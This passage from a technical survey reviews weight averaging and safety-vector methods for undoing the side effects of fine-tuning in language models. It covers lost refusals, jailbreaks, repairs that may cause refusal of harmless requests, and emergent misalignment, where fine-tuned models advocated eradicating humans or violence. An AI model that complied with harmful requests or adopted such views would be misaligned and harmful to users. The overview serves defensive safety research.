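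(1 − αᵢ)θ₀ + αᵢθ₁

where θ₀ and θ₁ here stand for that group's weights in the two models. The method then searches for the combination of shares that gives the highest reward without increasing the alignment tax.

With three equal groups of layers, for example, shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 keep half of the update in every layer. Shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 also keep half on average, but they return the early layers most of the way to the ancestor and leave the late layers mostly as they were after RLHF. If early layers hold general knowledge of language and late layers hold the style of reply, the second combination should keep more reward while recovering a similar amount of ability.

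Lin and colleagues report that separate ratios consistently improved the trade-off, including with other RLHF algorithms and with a larger model, Mistral-7B. Part of that improvement is guaranteed, because a single α is among the combinations available to the search, so a thorough search can't produce a worse result on the reward that guides it. A fairer test uses an evaluator that wasn't used in the search. Lin and colleagues evaluated Mistral-7B with an openly available preference model and GPT-4, which is more convincing provided that neither was also used to choose the ratios.

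Separate ratios could be useful for rollback if a habit and a skill depend on different layers, because averaging could then shrink them by different fractions. But the developer would need a score for the habit to guide the search for those ratios, and each extra ratio gives the search another way to exploit flaws in that score.

### Variety in reasoning

Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of answers that a model gives. This matters for mathematics and programming, where a developer can sample many attempts and keep the best one. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, and Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts is. If the model solves a given problem with probability ρ on each attempt, then for that problem

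Pass@K = 1 − (1 − ρ)^K

and the test score is the average over all problems.

Pass@1 and Pass@4 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each half the time. Its Pass@1 is 50% and its Pass@4 is 94%. Further training changes the success rates to 95% and 15%. Pass@1 rises to 55%, but Pass@4 falls to 74%, because four attempts at the second problem now succeed only 48% of the time.

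Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found this pattern in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They trained both for ten epochs (passes through the data) on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept improving, while Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked much earlier. Across 100 sampled solutions per test question, later Gemma checkpoints gave fewer distinct answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps. These checkpoints put most of their probability on a single line of reasoning for each question.

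Dang and colleagues used an early fine-tuning checkpoint, saved after the first epoch, as the ancestor and averaged it with later checkpoints at α = 0.5. Over a range of α, the average had a higher Pass@1 than the final checkpoint and a higher Pass@K than the early one. The averaged model also kept improving on both measures as training continued, which removed the reason to stop early to protect variety.

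Two other remedies sacrificed some Pass@1: stopping training at the peak of Pass@K, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Averaging improved both Pass@1 and Pass@K, and the gain carried over to practical use. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, Dang and colleagues picked one answer from many attempts by majority vote or with a reward model. The averaged Gemma did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

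When training continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, starting from the averaged model gave a higher Pass@1 with less data than starting from the final checkpoint. It also beat starting from the earlier checkpoint with the highest Pass@4. This makes sense because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts and learns little from problems the model never solves.

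Dang and colleagues also prove, for a much simplified problem, that reinforcement learning does not restore lost variety. The problem has several equally good actions and one bad one. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, training eventually settles on a single good action. With the penalty, the good actions keep their original proportions, so a model that starts out choosing one good action nine times as often as another still does so after training. In this setting, any lost variety has to be restored before reinforcement learning begins, and averaging is a way to do that that takes little compute.

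A repeat of the test used a larger instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for five epochs on a broad mixture of science, mathematics and coding problems. Pass@K never fell, but its growth slowed early. Averaging with the ancestor from the third epoch, when the slowdown began, again improved both measures on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

These results are about as favourable for rollback as those for image classifiers. Both endpoints learned the same task from the same data, and the unwanted narrowing grew gradually over the run. An early checkpoint would not help remove a behaviour that the model learned in the first epoch.

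### Adding a language

Preserving a skill that the ancestor mostly lacks is a harder test of averaging. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to Wolof, a language spoken mostly in Senegal that open models support poorly. They trained all the weights, because they consider LoRA less suited to adding a language, and then averaged the result with the ancestor to limit the forgetting of other abilities. The ancestor, which they call the base model, was probably instruction-tuned, since they hoped to preserve its instruction following and safety.

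They tried a range of ratios and settled on 0.4 for the ancestor and 0.6 for the adapted model (α = 0.6). By their criteria, it was worth giving up 40% of an update that taught the model a largely new language. This is some evidence that averaging can work when the endpoints have quite different skills. But they chose the ratio to balance Wolof against everything else they wanted to keep, so it doesn't show on its own how much Wolof the model lost.

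For some models they added a stage of preference training after the Wolof stage. The preference data were about 98% English and contained no Wolof. They then averaged three checkpoints with equal weights: the ancestor, the Wolof model and the final model. Let τ_W be the update from the Wolof stage and τ_P the update from preference training. The average is

⅓θ₀ + ⅓(θ₀ + τ_W) + ⅓(θ₀ + τ_W + τ_P) = θ₀ + ⅔τ_W + ⅓τ_P

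Averaging the three checkpoints with equal weights keeps two thirds of the Wolof update but only one third of the preference update, because two of the three checkpoints include the Wolof update. A developer could use this kind of average to undo mostly the last stage of training. Lecorvé and colleagues report that the stages after Wolof tuning helped more in larger models.

### Averages that lost abilities

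In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 combinations of models and training stages. They tested merging on three of the resulting models and concluded that it does not reliably reduce forgetting.

These experiments measure forgetting and gains on each question separately. A question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards counts as forgotten, and the reverse counts as a gain. A benchmark average can hide both, because accuracy stays the same if a model forgets the answers to 15% of the questions and gains the answers to another 15%.

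Harmon and colleagues also correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If a model with accuracy a guesses at random among k options whenever it can't answer a question, a fraction (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers are lucky guesses. At 70% accuracy with four options, lucky guesses account for 10 points, so the model answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing.

One of the three models was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was made by training the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B extensively on code. They averaged it with Qwen2.5-7B in proportions of 20:80 and 80:20. The table shows accuracy after the correction for guessing.

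| Subject | Pretrained ancestor | Coding model | Average labelled 0.2 | Average labelled 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 60.8% | 67.2% | 67.4% | 65.2% |
| Knowledge | 58.4% | 56.4% | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Liberal arts | 74.2% | 67.6% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| Language | 45.1% | 43.2% | 39.1% | 37.4% |
| Culture | 64.8% | 60.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| Logic | 52.5% | 51.9% | 43.7% | 31.0% |

In the paper's formula, α is the ancestor's share, so if the labels follow the formula, the averages labelled 0.8 and 0.2 are 80% and 20% ancestor. The average labelled 0.2 recovered about 40% of what the coding model had lost in liberal arts, the kind of result averaging is supposed to give. But in language, culture and logic, both averages did worse than either of the models they came from. The ancestor and the coding model were almost equally good at logic, and the average labelled 0.8 scored about 21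 points below both.

Averaging the two sets of weights along an arc, as Hu and colleagues did in their main experiments, generally gave even worse results. One such average scored 15.1% on culture.

Some of this loss may come from how the models present their answers rather than from missing knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that coding models sometimes put an answer inside code, where the scoring program misses it, and that measured forgetting depends heavily on the prompt. Presentation can't explain all of the loss, because the coding model itself scored well on the same questions. The averaged models may have done worse when they had to write out several steps of reasoning.

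The other two models had the same instruction-tuned ancestor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both had trained on long examples of reasoning. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall when averaged with the ancestor, though it forgot a moderate number of answers. Even a small share of the ancestor seriously harmed OpenThinker3-7B, whose averages often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Model size and type of ancestor can't explain the difference, since they were the same in both cases.

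Harmon et al. suggest that their merges may have failed because they used only two checkpoints, whereas other work often merges eight or more, or because their checkpoints were unusually far apart in weight space. The number of checkpoints is an unlikely cause, because Wortsman et al., Lin et al. and Dang et al. all succeeded with two. Distance is more plausible, since training on a huge collection of code probably moves the weights much further than a short round of RLHF does. Harmon et al. present this only as a hypothesis, but a developer can guard against such failures by testing a few points on the line between the two checkpoints before relying on any of them.

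### How developers choose α

The simplest rule is to use α = 0.5, which was close to the best value across a range of experiments by Wortsman and colleagues and did reasonably well on every dataset Dang and colleagues tried. The alternative is to try several values and keep the one that scores best, as Lecorvé and colleagues did. A more elaborate version of this search uses a separate ratio for each group of layers.

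A search over α can use only what the developer measures, and scores on the new task may hardly depend on α. In the first bird experiment, accuracy on the trained species varied by less than half a point between α = 0.5 and α = 1, while accuracy on the other birds varied by almost eleven. In the second, α = 0.75 scored 0.02 points higher than α = 0.5 on the trained species, which is surely noise. A developer who chose α = 0.75 for that reason would have unknowingly lost two points of accuracy on the other birds.

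The coding model is a worse example. The average labelled 0.2 scored higher than both of the models it came from on common-sense questions, but about eight points lower than them on logic. A developer who tested only common sense would have had good reason to adopt it.

Adding one more task to the search is only a partial solution. Lin and colleagues tried an existing merging method that tunes its ratios for a single task, and it did little to reduce forgetting on the others. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar problem with fine-tuning itself, where small changes in the training settings greatly altered robustness and the best settings could not be identified from accuracy on the target task.

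Behavioural traits are easier to overlook than abilities, because a developer has to suspect a trait before testing for it. Lecorvé and colleagues use an unusually broad benchmark of 63 tasks, but the four that concern safety are all in English. A model could refuse harmful requests in English and comply with them in Wolof, and a search over α using these tasks would not detect it. Averaging may restore refusals that fine-tuning weakened, but only a test in Wolof could show whether α = 0.6 does so for Wolof speakers.

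If scores on the new task are nearly flat, a sensible policy is to choose the smallest α that keeps them within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of one point, this policy gives α = 0.25 in both bird experiments, and accuracy on the other birds is then slightly above the ancestor's. The policy moves the model as far back as possible without losing much of the new skill, so it gives some protection against unmeasured harm.

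That protection depends on the ancestor being better than the fine-tuned model in the respects nobody measured. This is a reasonable assumption when the ancestor is a well-behaved instruction-tuned model and the fine-tuning was task-specific, but not when the ancestor is only pretrained.

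## Repairing safety behaviour lost in fine-tuning

Restoring lost refusals is an unusually direct test of partial rollback in a language model. The original instruction-tuned model refuses most harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refuses fewer. The developer knows which behaviour to restore and can compare the edited model with the original on the same requests.

The loss of safety behaviour in fine-tuning can be large, and it grows with training. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary tasks and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. The rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning. It rose to 7.6% after five passes through a set of school mathematics problems and to 14.5% after twenty. When the model was trained to write database queries instead,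 the rate rose to 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after twenty.

### Averaging with the ancestor

In December 2024, Farn and colleagues tested weight averaging as a way to repair safety behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on four tasks, three times per task with different random seeds, and averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model. An automatic classifier judged the models' answers to harmful requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The table shows the HEx-PHI results. The original model complied with 1.2% of the HEx-PHI requests.

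| Task | Task score: ancestor | Task score: fine-tuned | Task score: averaged | Attack success: fine-tuned | Attack success: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Averaging undid 92% of the damage from medical fine-tuning, 71% from code, 62% from reasoning and 45% from tool use, without lowering any task score. On the medical task, both the task score and attack success generally rose with α. Farn and colleagues put the best balance at α = 0.5 to 0.6.

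They chose α by task score alone, so the safety gains depended partly on luck. Averaging the medical models along an arc instead of a straight line gave a task score of 0.58, but attack success was still 24.3%. After a LoRA fine-tune, the two sets of weights are so close that the arc and the line should nearly coincide. A different α could therefore explain much of the gap. However, they report that attack success rose faster with α along the arc. This is hard to explain by geometry and may reflect a difference in implementation.

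Two other models had lost less safety in medical fine-tuning. Attack success for Gemma-2B rose from 3.0% to 7.0%, and averaging brought it down to 4.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it rose from 5.9% to 9.8%, and averaging brought it down to 1.9%. That is below the original model's rate, so averaging did more than move the model part of the way back to its original behaviour.

Later work suggests that such good results won't occur everywhere. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging a reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model it was derived from could leave it unable to finish an answer. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Model Stock, which sets the averaging ratio from the geometry of the weights. Model Stock had worked well in the medical experiment by Farn and colleagues, with attack success of 2.1%. On a mathematics model, it cut accuracy from 59.7% to 2.6% and raised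 the share of unsafe answers from 47% to 60%. That model was derived from the pretrained Llama-3-8B, which had little refusal behaviour to restore.

Newer repair methods add a safety vector instead. The papers that propose them don't include simply averaging the fine-tuned weights with the aligned ancestor's in their main comparisons, so it is unclear how much the added complexity helps.

### Adding a safety vector

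A safety vector is the weight difference between a safety-aligned model and an unaligned counterpart. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced a repair called RESTA that adds such a vector to the fine-tuned model. They could have subtracted the pretrained model from the aligned one, but that difference also contains everything the model learned about being helpful. They made the unaligned counterpart themselves:

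1. Take the aligned ancestor θ₀, here Llama-2-7B-Chat.
2. Fine-tune it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers to get an unaligned model, θ_h.
3. Compute the safety vector s = θ₀ − θ_h.
4. Add λs to the fine-tuned model, with λ = 0.5.

The vector from the ancestor to the unaligned model is a proxy vector for harmful compliance, and s is that vector with its sign reversed. RESTA is therefore proxy subtraction written as an addition. Written with the task vector τ, the two repairs give

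safety vector: θ₁ + λs = θ₀ + τ + λs

averaging: (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ = θ₀ + ατ

Averaging shrinks the whole task vector τ, while RESTA keeps all of τ and adds a correction s from a different fine-tune. The two methods can produce the same weights only if s points exactly opposite to τ.

In the two-weight example from the start, fine-tuning moved the weights from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.4, 1.6), with the skill in the first weight and the habit in the second. If harmful fine-tuning takes the ancestor to (1.1, 1.2), then s = (−0.1, 0.8). Adding half of s to the fine-tuned model gives (1.35, 2.0), which removes the whole habit and an eighth of the skill. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the ancestor at α = 0.5 gives (1.2, 1.8), which removes half of each.

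Bhardwaj and colleagues justify the method by writing the task vector as an ideal update minus some multiple of s. Any vector can be written this way, with any multiple, so the equation explains nothing unless one also assumes that the ideal update has no effect on safety. That assumption has to be tested experimentally.

The experiments used five fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one each for Chinese instructions, Hindi instructions, English instructions, code and mathematics. Each was made twice, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. GPT-4 judged the answers to four sets of harmful questions, and the table shows the share it judged harmful, averaged over the five fine-tunes.

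| Questions | Ancestor | LoRA fine-tune | LoRA plus safety vector | Full fine-tune | Full plus safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

The safety vector undid 65–85% of the damage in the LoRA models and at least 87% in the fully fine-tuned ones. The 100 harmful questions came from CatQA, so the other three sets are a fairer test.

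The safety vector weakened the new skills only slightly in absolute terms, but some of them had improved only slightly. The LoRA code model solved 15.9% of programming problems, up from the ancestor's 11.6%, and the safety vector reduced this to 14.6%. That loss is nearly 30% of the gain, but only two of the test's 164 problems. The mathematics score did not change.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried thinning the task vector before adding s, using DARE (drop and rescale), which sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.3, an entry of 0.7 becomes either 0 or 1.0, and its expected value is still 0.7. On average, then, DARE moves the model no closer to its ancestor. The hope is that changing fewer weights will reduce interference with the safety vector. Thinning seems to matter little. Averaged over the three sets other than CatQA, it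 lowered the harmful share from 6.2% to 5.1% in the LoRA models but raised it from 1.6% to 1.8% in the fully fine-tuned ones.

The repair was less complete in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, the ancestor gave harmful answers to 10% of the questions, the LoRA models to 54% and the repaired ones to 27%. On a Chinese translation the figures were 15%, 55% and 38%. The safety vector came from English questions, so it may have restored refusals that depend partly on English wording.

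### Keeping a low-rank part of the safety vector

A harmful fine-tune changes more than refusals, so its safety vector can damage other abilities. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to keep only the part that matters for safety. Their vector comes from fine-tuning the aligned model on 500 harmful questions and answers. They then process each linear layer as follows:

1. Run 128 harmful requests, paired with refusals, through the aligned model and record the layer's outputs.
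2. Standardise the outputs and find their main directions by singular value decomposition. Direction i has a singular value σᵢ, and its share of the total is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ².
3. Add up the entropy terms −pᵢ log pᵢ, starting with the largest singular value, until they pass a chosen fraction η of the total. Keep the r directions used so far as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Project the layer's part of the safety vector onto those directions and add the result to the fine-tuned model, giving θ₁ + λUUᵀs.

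A further setting gives more weight to the directions with the largest singular values.

The entropy rule lets the number of directions differ between layers. Suppose three directions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the variation. Their entropy terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the first direction supplies only 31% of the entropy. With η = 0.5, the rule keeps two directions, whereas a rule based on variation would keep one.

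The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ordinary RESTA as the baseline. The first two tasks, sorting news stories and sorting questions by topic, are scored by accuracy. The third, answering medical questions, is scored by BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Refusal rates are for AdvBench and CatQA.

| Task | Fine-tuned: score | Fine-tuned: refusals | RESTA: score | RESTA: refusals | LSSF: score | LSSF: refusals |
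|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.86 | 4%, 12% | 0.69 | 51%, 72% | 0.85 | 100%, 100% |
| Question topics | 0.63 | 4%, 12% | 0.25 | 33%, 62% | 0.64 | 100%, 99% |
| Medical answers | 0.44 | 11%, 12% | 0.18 | 91%, 97% | 0.42 | 99%, 99% |

LSSF did far better than RESTA on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the gap was much smaller, and on news topics the two methods had the same accuracy and almost the same refusal rates. RESTA's weak results on Llama may therefore partly reflect a strength setting that didn't suit that model. The fine-tuning sets also appear to have contained harmful examples, so the damage did not come from benign data alone.

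The published steps include no explanation of why the kept directions should be specific to safety. These directions are the ones in which a layer's output varies most on harmful requests and refusals, and much of that variation must reflect grammar, topic and position in the sentence. Comparing the layer's outputs on harmful and harmless requests would be a more natural way to isolate refusal.

The projection also shares two weaknesses with the decomposition by Damirchi and colleagues. It doesn't account for which inputs trigger the change, and it may reduce damage simply by shortening the vector. The main results don't compare the projected vector with the whole vector scaled down to the same length, or with a projection onto random directions. Either comparison would show whether the chosen directions matter.

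### Training the safety vector in tangent space

Wu and colleagues change how the safety vector is made. Their method, EnchTable, does the harmful fine-tune on a linearised copy of an aligned model, because linearised task vectors tend to interfere less with one another. The aligned model needs only the same architecture as the model under repair, so one vector can serve many fine-tunes. The steps are:

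1. Fine-tune the linearised model on harmful questions and answers.
2. Subtract the resulting weights from the aligned model's weights to get s.
3. Rescale s to a fixed fraction of the task vector's length, one tenth by default.
4. In each layer, compute an interference score from the overlap between the main singular vectors of s and those of τ, and multiply that layer's part of s by e^(−score).
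5. Add the result to the fine-tuned model.

A layer with no overlap scores 0 and receives its full share of the safety vector. A score of 1 reduces the share to 37%, and a score of 3 reduces it to 5%.

The next table shows the average share of unsafe answers across four sets of harmful questions, followed by the task score. The EnchTable column reports the version that edits only the middle feed-forward layers.

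| Model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2%, 0.674 | 2.0%, 0.616 | 1.9%, 0.644 |
| Mathematics | 47.1%, 0.597 | 4.2%, 0.443 | 0.6%, 0.596 |
| Medicine | 8.3%, 0.737 | 23.3%, 0.617 | 0.2%, 0.738 |

RESTA made the medical model both less safe and less accurate, so adding a safety vector without enough care can make a model worse. EnchTable kept nearly all of the task performance, though on code it was only modestly better than RESTA.

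These results are weaker evidence about rollback than they appear. Wu and colleagues describe the unsafe answers as a loss of alignment in fine-tuning, and their safety standard is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gives 3.0% unsafe answers. But they describe the code and mathematics models as built on the original Llama-3-8B, which suggests that these were fine-tuned from the pretrained model and not from the Instruct version. If so, they never had that level of safety, and EnchTable gave them refusals from another descendant of the same pretrained model.

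Another of their experiments does test rollback, because it fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself. Training on code with LoRA raised unsafe answers to 27.3%. EnchTable lowered that to 5.1% and changed the coding score only from 0.601 to 0.595. RESTA left the coding score at 0.601 and unsafe answers at 27.6%. Since RESTA changed almost nothing, it probably scaled its safety vector too low, and its result is weak evidence about ordinary safety vectors.

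Zhang and colleagues independently tested EnchTable on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. Attack success fell from 97.4% to 5.4%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.0%. Attack success was 1.5% before fine-tuning, so EnchTable reversed about 96% of the increase.

Wu and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time on the code model, editing only the attention layers.

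| Safety vector | Unsafe answers | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-space vector, not rescaled | 80.6% | 0.674 |
| Ordinary vector, rescaled | 63.7% | 0.577 |
| Tangent-space vector, rescaled | 2.9% | 0.632 |

Without rescaling, the tangent-space vector had no visible effect, presumably because it was too short. Wu and colleagues present the rescaling as protection against a safety vector that is too large, but here it seems mainly to have enlarged a small one.

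The last two rows are a fairer comparison, because step 3 gives both vectors the same length before the layer-by-layer adjustment. At that length, the tangent-space vector was better on both measures. This is good evidence that linearised training improved the vector's direction. Ordinary vectors can also work, since RESTA reached 2.0% unsafe answers on the same model with a coding score of 0.616.

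Wu and colleagues found that lengthening the added vector reduced unsafe answers until the vector was about 0.12 times as long as the task vector. Beyond that length, unsafe answers rose again. Coding scores fell throughout.

### Whether safety has its own directions

The refinements assume that safety occupies a small set of directions in weight space, separate from those used for general ability. Zhou and colleagues explicitly describe the safety subspace as isolated from general capabilities. The evidence that this subspace is low-rank differs from the evidence that it is separate.

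Gradient measurements by Zhang and colleagues support the view that safety gradients are low-rank, meaning that they are concentrated in a few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten main directions contained 85% of the gradient for refusing harmful requests, compared with 45% for solving mathematics problems and 35% for writing database queries. Mistral and Qwen models showed a similar gap. The main directions from a single refusal example also overlapped with those from a whole batch by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

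The low rank of safety gradients may come partly from the form of refusals. Each token adds at most one direction to a layer's gradient, and refusals are short and similar to one another, whereas solutions to mathematics problems are longer and more varied. Gradients from short, uniform, harmless replies would be a useful control. If they were also concentrated in a few directions, low rank would not be specific to safety.

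Low rank doesn't imply separateness, because even a single direction can overlap with the gradient of a wanted trait. Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine between the safety gradient and the mathematics or code gradient fluctuated around zero during training and was mostly negative, so learning the task often pushed the weights against safety. If the two sets of directions were isolated, ordinary fine-tuning should do little harm to refusals.

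The overlap between task and safety updates may be small enough to remove with little loss of task accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method that acts during fine-tuning and so requires control of the training run. At each step, it compares the task gradient with the gradient from one refusal example. If the two conflict, it removes the refusal gradient's main directions from the task update. After mathematics training, the model's accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the attack success rate was 0%, compared with 7.6%. Removing ten directions was enough. Removing 100 or 1,000 noticeably reduced mathematics accuracy, which would be consistent with the larger set including directions needed for the task.

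That experiment tested whether a model can still do a task without the safety directions. A repair also depends on whether a push towards safety leaves other abilities intact. In the most relevant test, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Resistance to one family of jailbreaks rose from 81% to 92%, but accuracy fell from 68.3% to 20.0% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and from 81.7% to 35.0% on IFEval. When they added only the low-rank part of this update to the original model, resistance was again 92%, and accuracy was 68.5% on BBH and 81.9% on IFEval.

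The full safety update therefore did great damage to other abilities, possibly because the jailbreak data taught a new answer format as well as refusal. The low-rank part kept the measured benefit without the measured damage, which is the strongest evidence here that a selective safety edit is possible. This suggests that some directions strengthen refusals with little harm to the abilities these benchmarks cover, but it doesn't show that the edit affects safety alone.

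### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Task scores rule out that extreme, but they come from requests that don't sound dangerous, such as sorting news stories or solving equations, so they would not reveal a model that had begun to refuse questions about medicine doses, computer security or the history of a war. Some multiple-choice tests can't detect refusals at all because they only compare the probabilities of the listed answers.

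The main results of the five papers don't include how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues mention excessive caution as a risk of other methods, but their main safety measures cover only responses to harmful requests.

A hypothetical example shows how a repair could make a model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose the ancestor refuses a harmful request with log-odds of 4 (98% of the time) and a harmless but alarming one with log-odds of −4 (2%). Fine-tuning lowers the log-odds for the harmful request to 0.4 (60%) and leaves the other unchanged. A safety vector that adds 3.6 to the log-odds of refusing anything alarming restores the 98% refusal rate for the harmful request, but it also raises the rate for the harmless one to 40%. If fine-tuning had lowered both log-odds by 3.6, the same vector would have restored both.

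Averaging seems less likely to overshoot in this way because it adds nothing from a separate harmful fine-tune. But it can still overshoot, as it did with the Llama-3.1 average that complied less than either endpoint.

Several repaired models are safer than the reference models they were meant to match, which is consistent with overshooting. EnchTable's code, mathematics and medical models gave fewer unsafe answers than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When users disguised harmful requests as role play or slang, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an unsafe rate of 30–60%, while the edited models stayed below 10%. The method that acts during training had a larger effect on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The attack success rate was 23.6% before any fine-tuning and 1.8% after mathematics training with that method.

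Lower compliance with harmful requests is usually welcome, but it could mean either that these models recognise such requests better or that they have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind. Running the ancestor and the repaired model on the same alarming but harmless requests would distinguish the two explanations, and would take far less computation than making the safety vector.

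## Evidence from emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harder to address than weakened refusals because the damage appears on subjects that the training data never mentioned, so the developer may not know which behaviour to restore. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model advocated eradicating humans and suggested violence as a way to make money. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

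Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count misaligned behaviour as emergent only if the prompt and the harmful content are both outside the training domain and the change is more than a loss of ability.

In the emergent misalignment experiments, every training example teaches both the narrow lesson and the broad trait, whereas in the unlearning experiments the good and bad behaviour came from different examples. Removing the bad examples would therefore leave nothing to train on, so there is no retrained reference. The nearest substitute is a model trained on the same prompts with good answers, which Domingues and colleagues use as a control. It shows how the topic and format affect a model, but it doesn't learn the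 narrow lesson.

That lesson is usually harmful too, but in these experiments it represents a skill worth keeping. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suggest that someone might want a model that writes convincing bad medical advice to test medical students but grades their answers honestly.

Most papers have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Papers also differ in which answers they include in the total. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for example, leaves out refusals. Rates are therefore best compared within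 one experiment.

### What harmful fine-tunes have in common

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (Arturi, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the weight updates from fine-tuning on several narrow harmful datasets. The updates had relatively high cosine similarities and lay partly in the same low-dimensional subspaces. Interpolating linearly between the weights of two of the misaligned models produced models that were also coherent and broadly misaligned.

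This last result might look like a test of interpolation, but neither endpoint was the ancestor. Suppose that two updates consist of a shared part s and separate parts u₁ and u₂. The average of the two fine-tuned models is then

½(θ₀ + s + u₁) + ½(θ₀ + s + u₂) = θ₀ + s + ½u₁ + ½u₂

Averaging keeps the shared part, s, at full strength. If s carries the broad trait, the averaged model should be misaligned, as Arturi and colleagues found. Interpolating towards the ancestor shrinks s as well, and their experiment doesn't show what effect that has.

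A shared part s helps to locate the broad trait, because a developer could estimate s from other harmful fine-tunes and subtract it as a proxy vector. But the narrow lesson may also depend on s. In an invented model with three weights, medical fine-tuning produces the update (1, 0.5, 0) and financial fine-tuning produces (1, 0, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the shared part is (1, 0, 0). Suppose the broad trait has gradient (1, 0, 0), the medical lesson has gradient (0.8, 0.6, 0), and each is scored by the dot product of its gradient with the update. Subtracting the shared part from the medical model then removes the whole broad trait, but it also lowers the medical lesson's score from 1.1 to 0.3. The cosine similarity would still be 0.8 if the lesson depended only on the second weight, in which case the subtraction would leave the lesson intact.

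As with the personality vectors, some of the shared part may come from tone or format. Subtracting the matched control's update would cancel some of that.

### Adapters for the topic and adapters for the trait

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the division inside a single fine-tune. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice using only nine rank-one LoRA adapters, each in a different layer. A rank-one adapter adds baᵀ to a weight matrix. For an input x, this adds the vector b, scaled by the number aᵀx, to the layer's output, so a determines when the adapter acts and b determines what it does.

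Soligo and colleagues recorded these nine numbers on many answers and trained simple classifiers to tell the kinds of answer apart. Six adapters helped distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones on non-medical subjects. Two others distinguished medical misaligned answers from non-medical ones. The classifiers were only 60–69% accurate in the initial version, so the team also steered the model with each group of adapters.

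| Adapters used for steering | Misaligned answers | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| Six "general" adapters | 52% | no harmful answers about medicine |
| Two "medical" adapters | 75% | 7.7% of answers medically misaligned |
| Medical adapters added, general adapters subtracted | 13% | 30% of answers discuss medicine |

Soligo and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the adapters specialise. However, the two medical adapters produced more misalignment than the six general ones (second row), so a developer who kept only the medical adapters would probably keep some general misalignment too. Subtracting the general adapters did reduce misalignment, but the 30% in the last row counts any discussion of medicine, so it doesn't show that the model still gave the bad advice it was trained to give.

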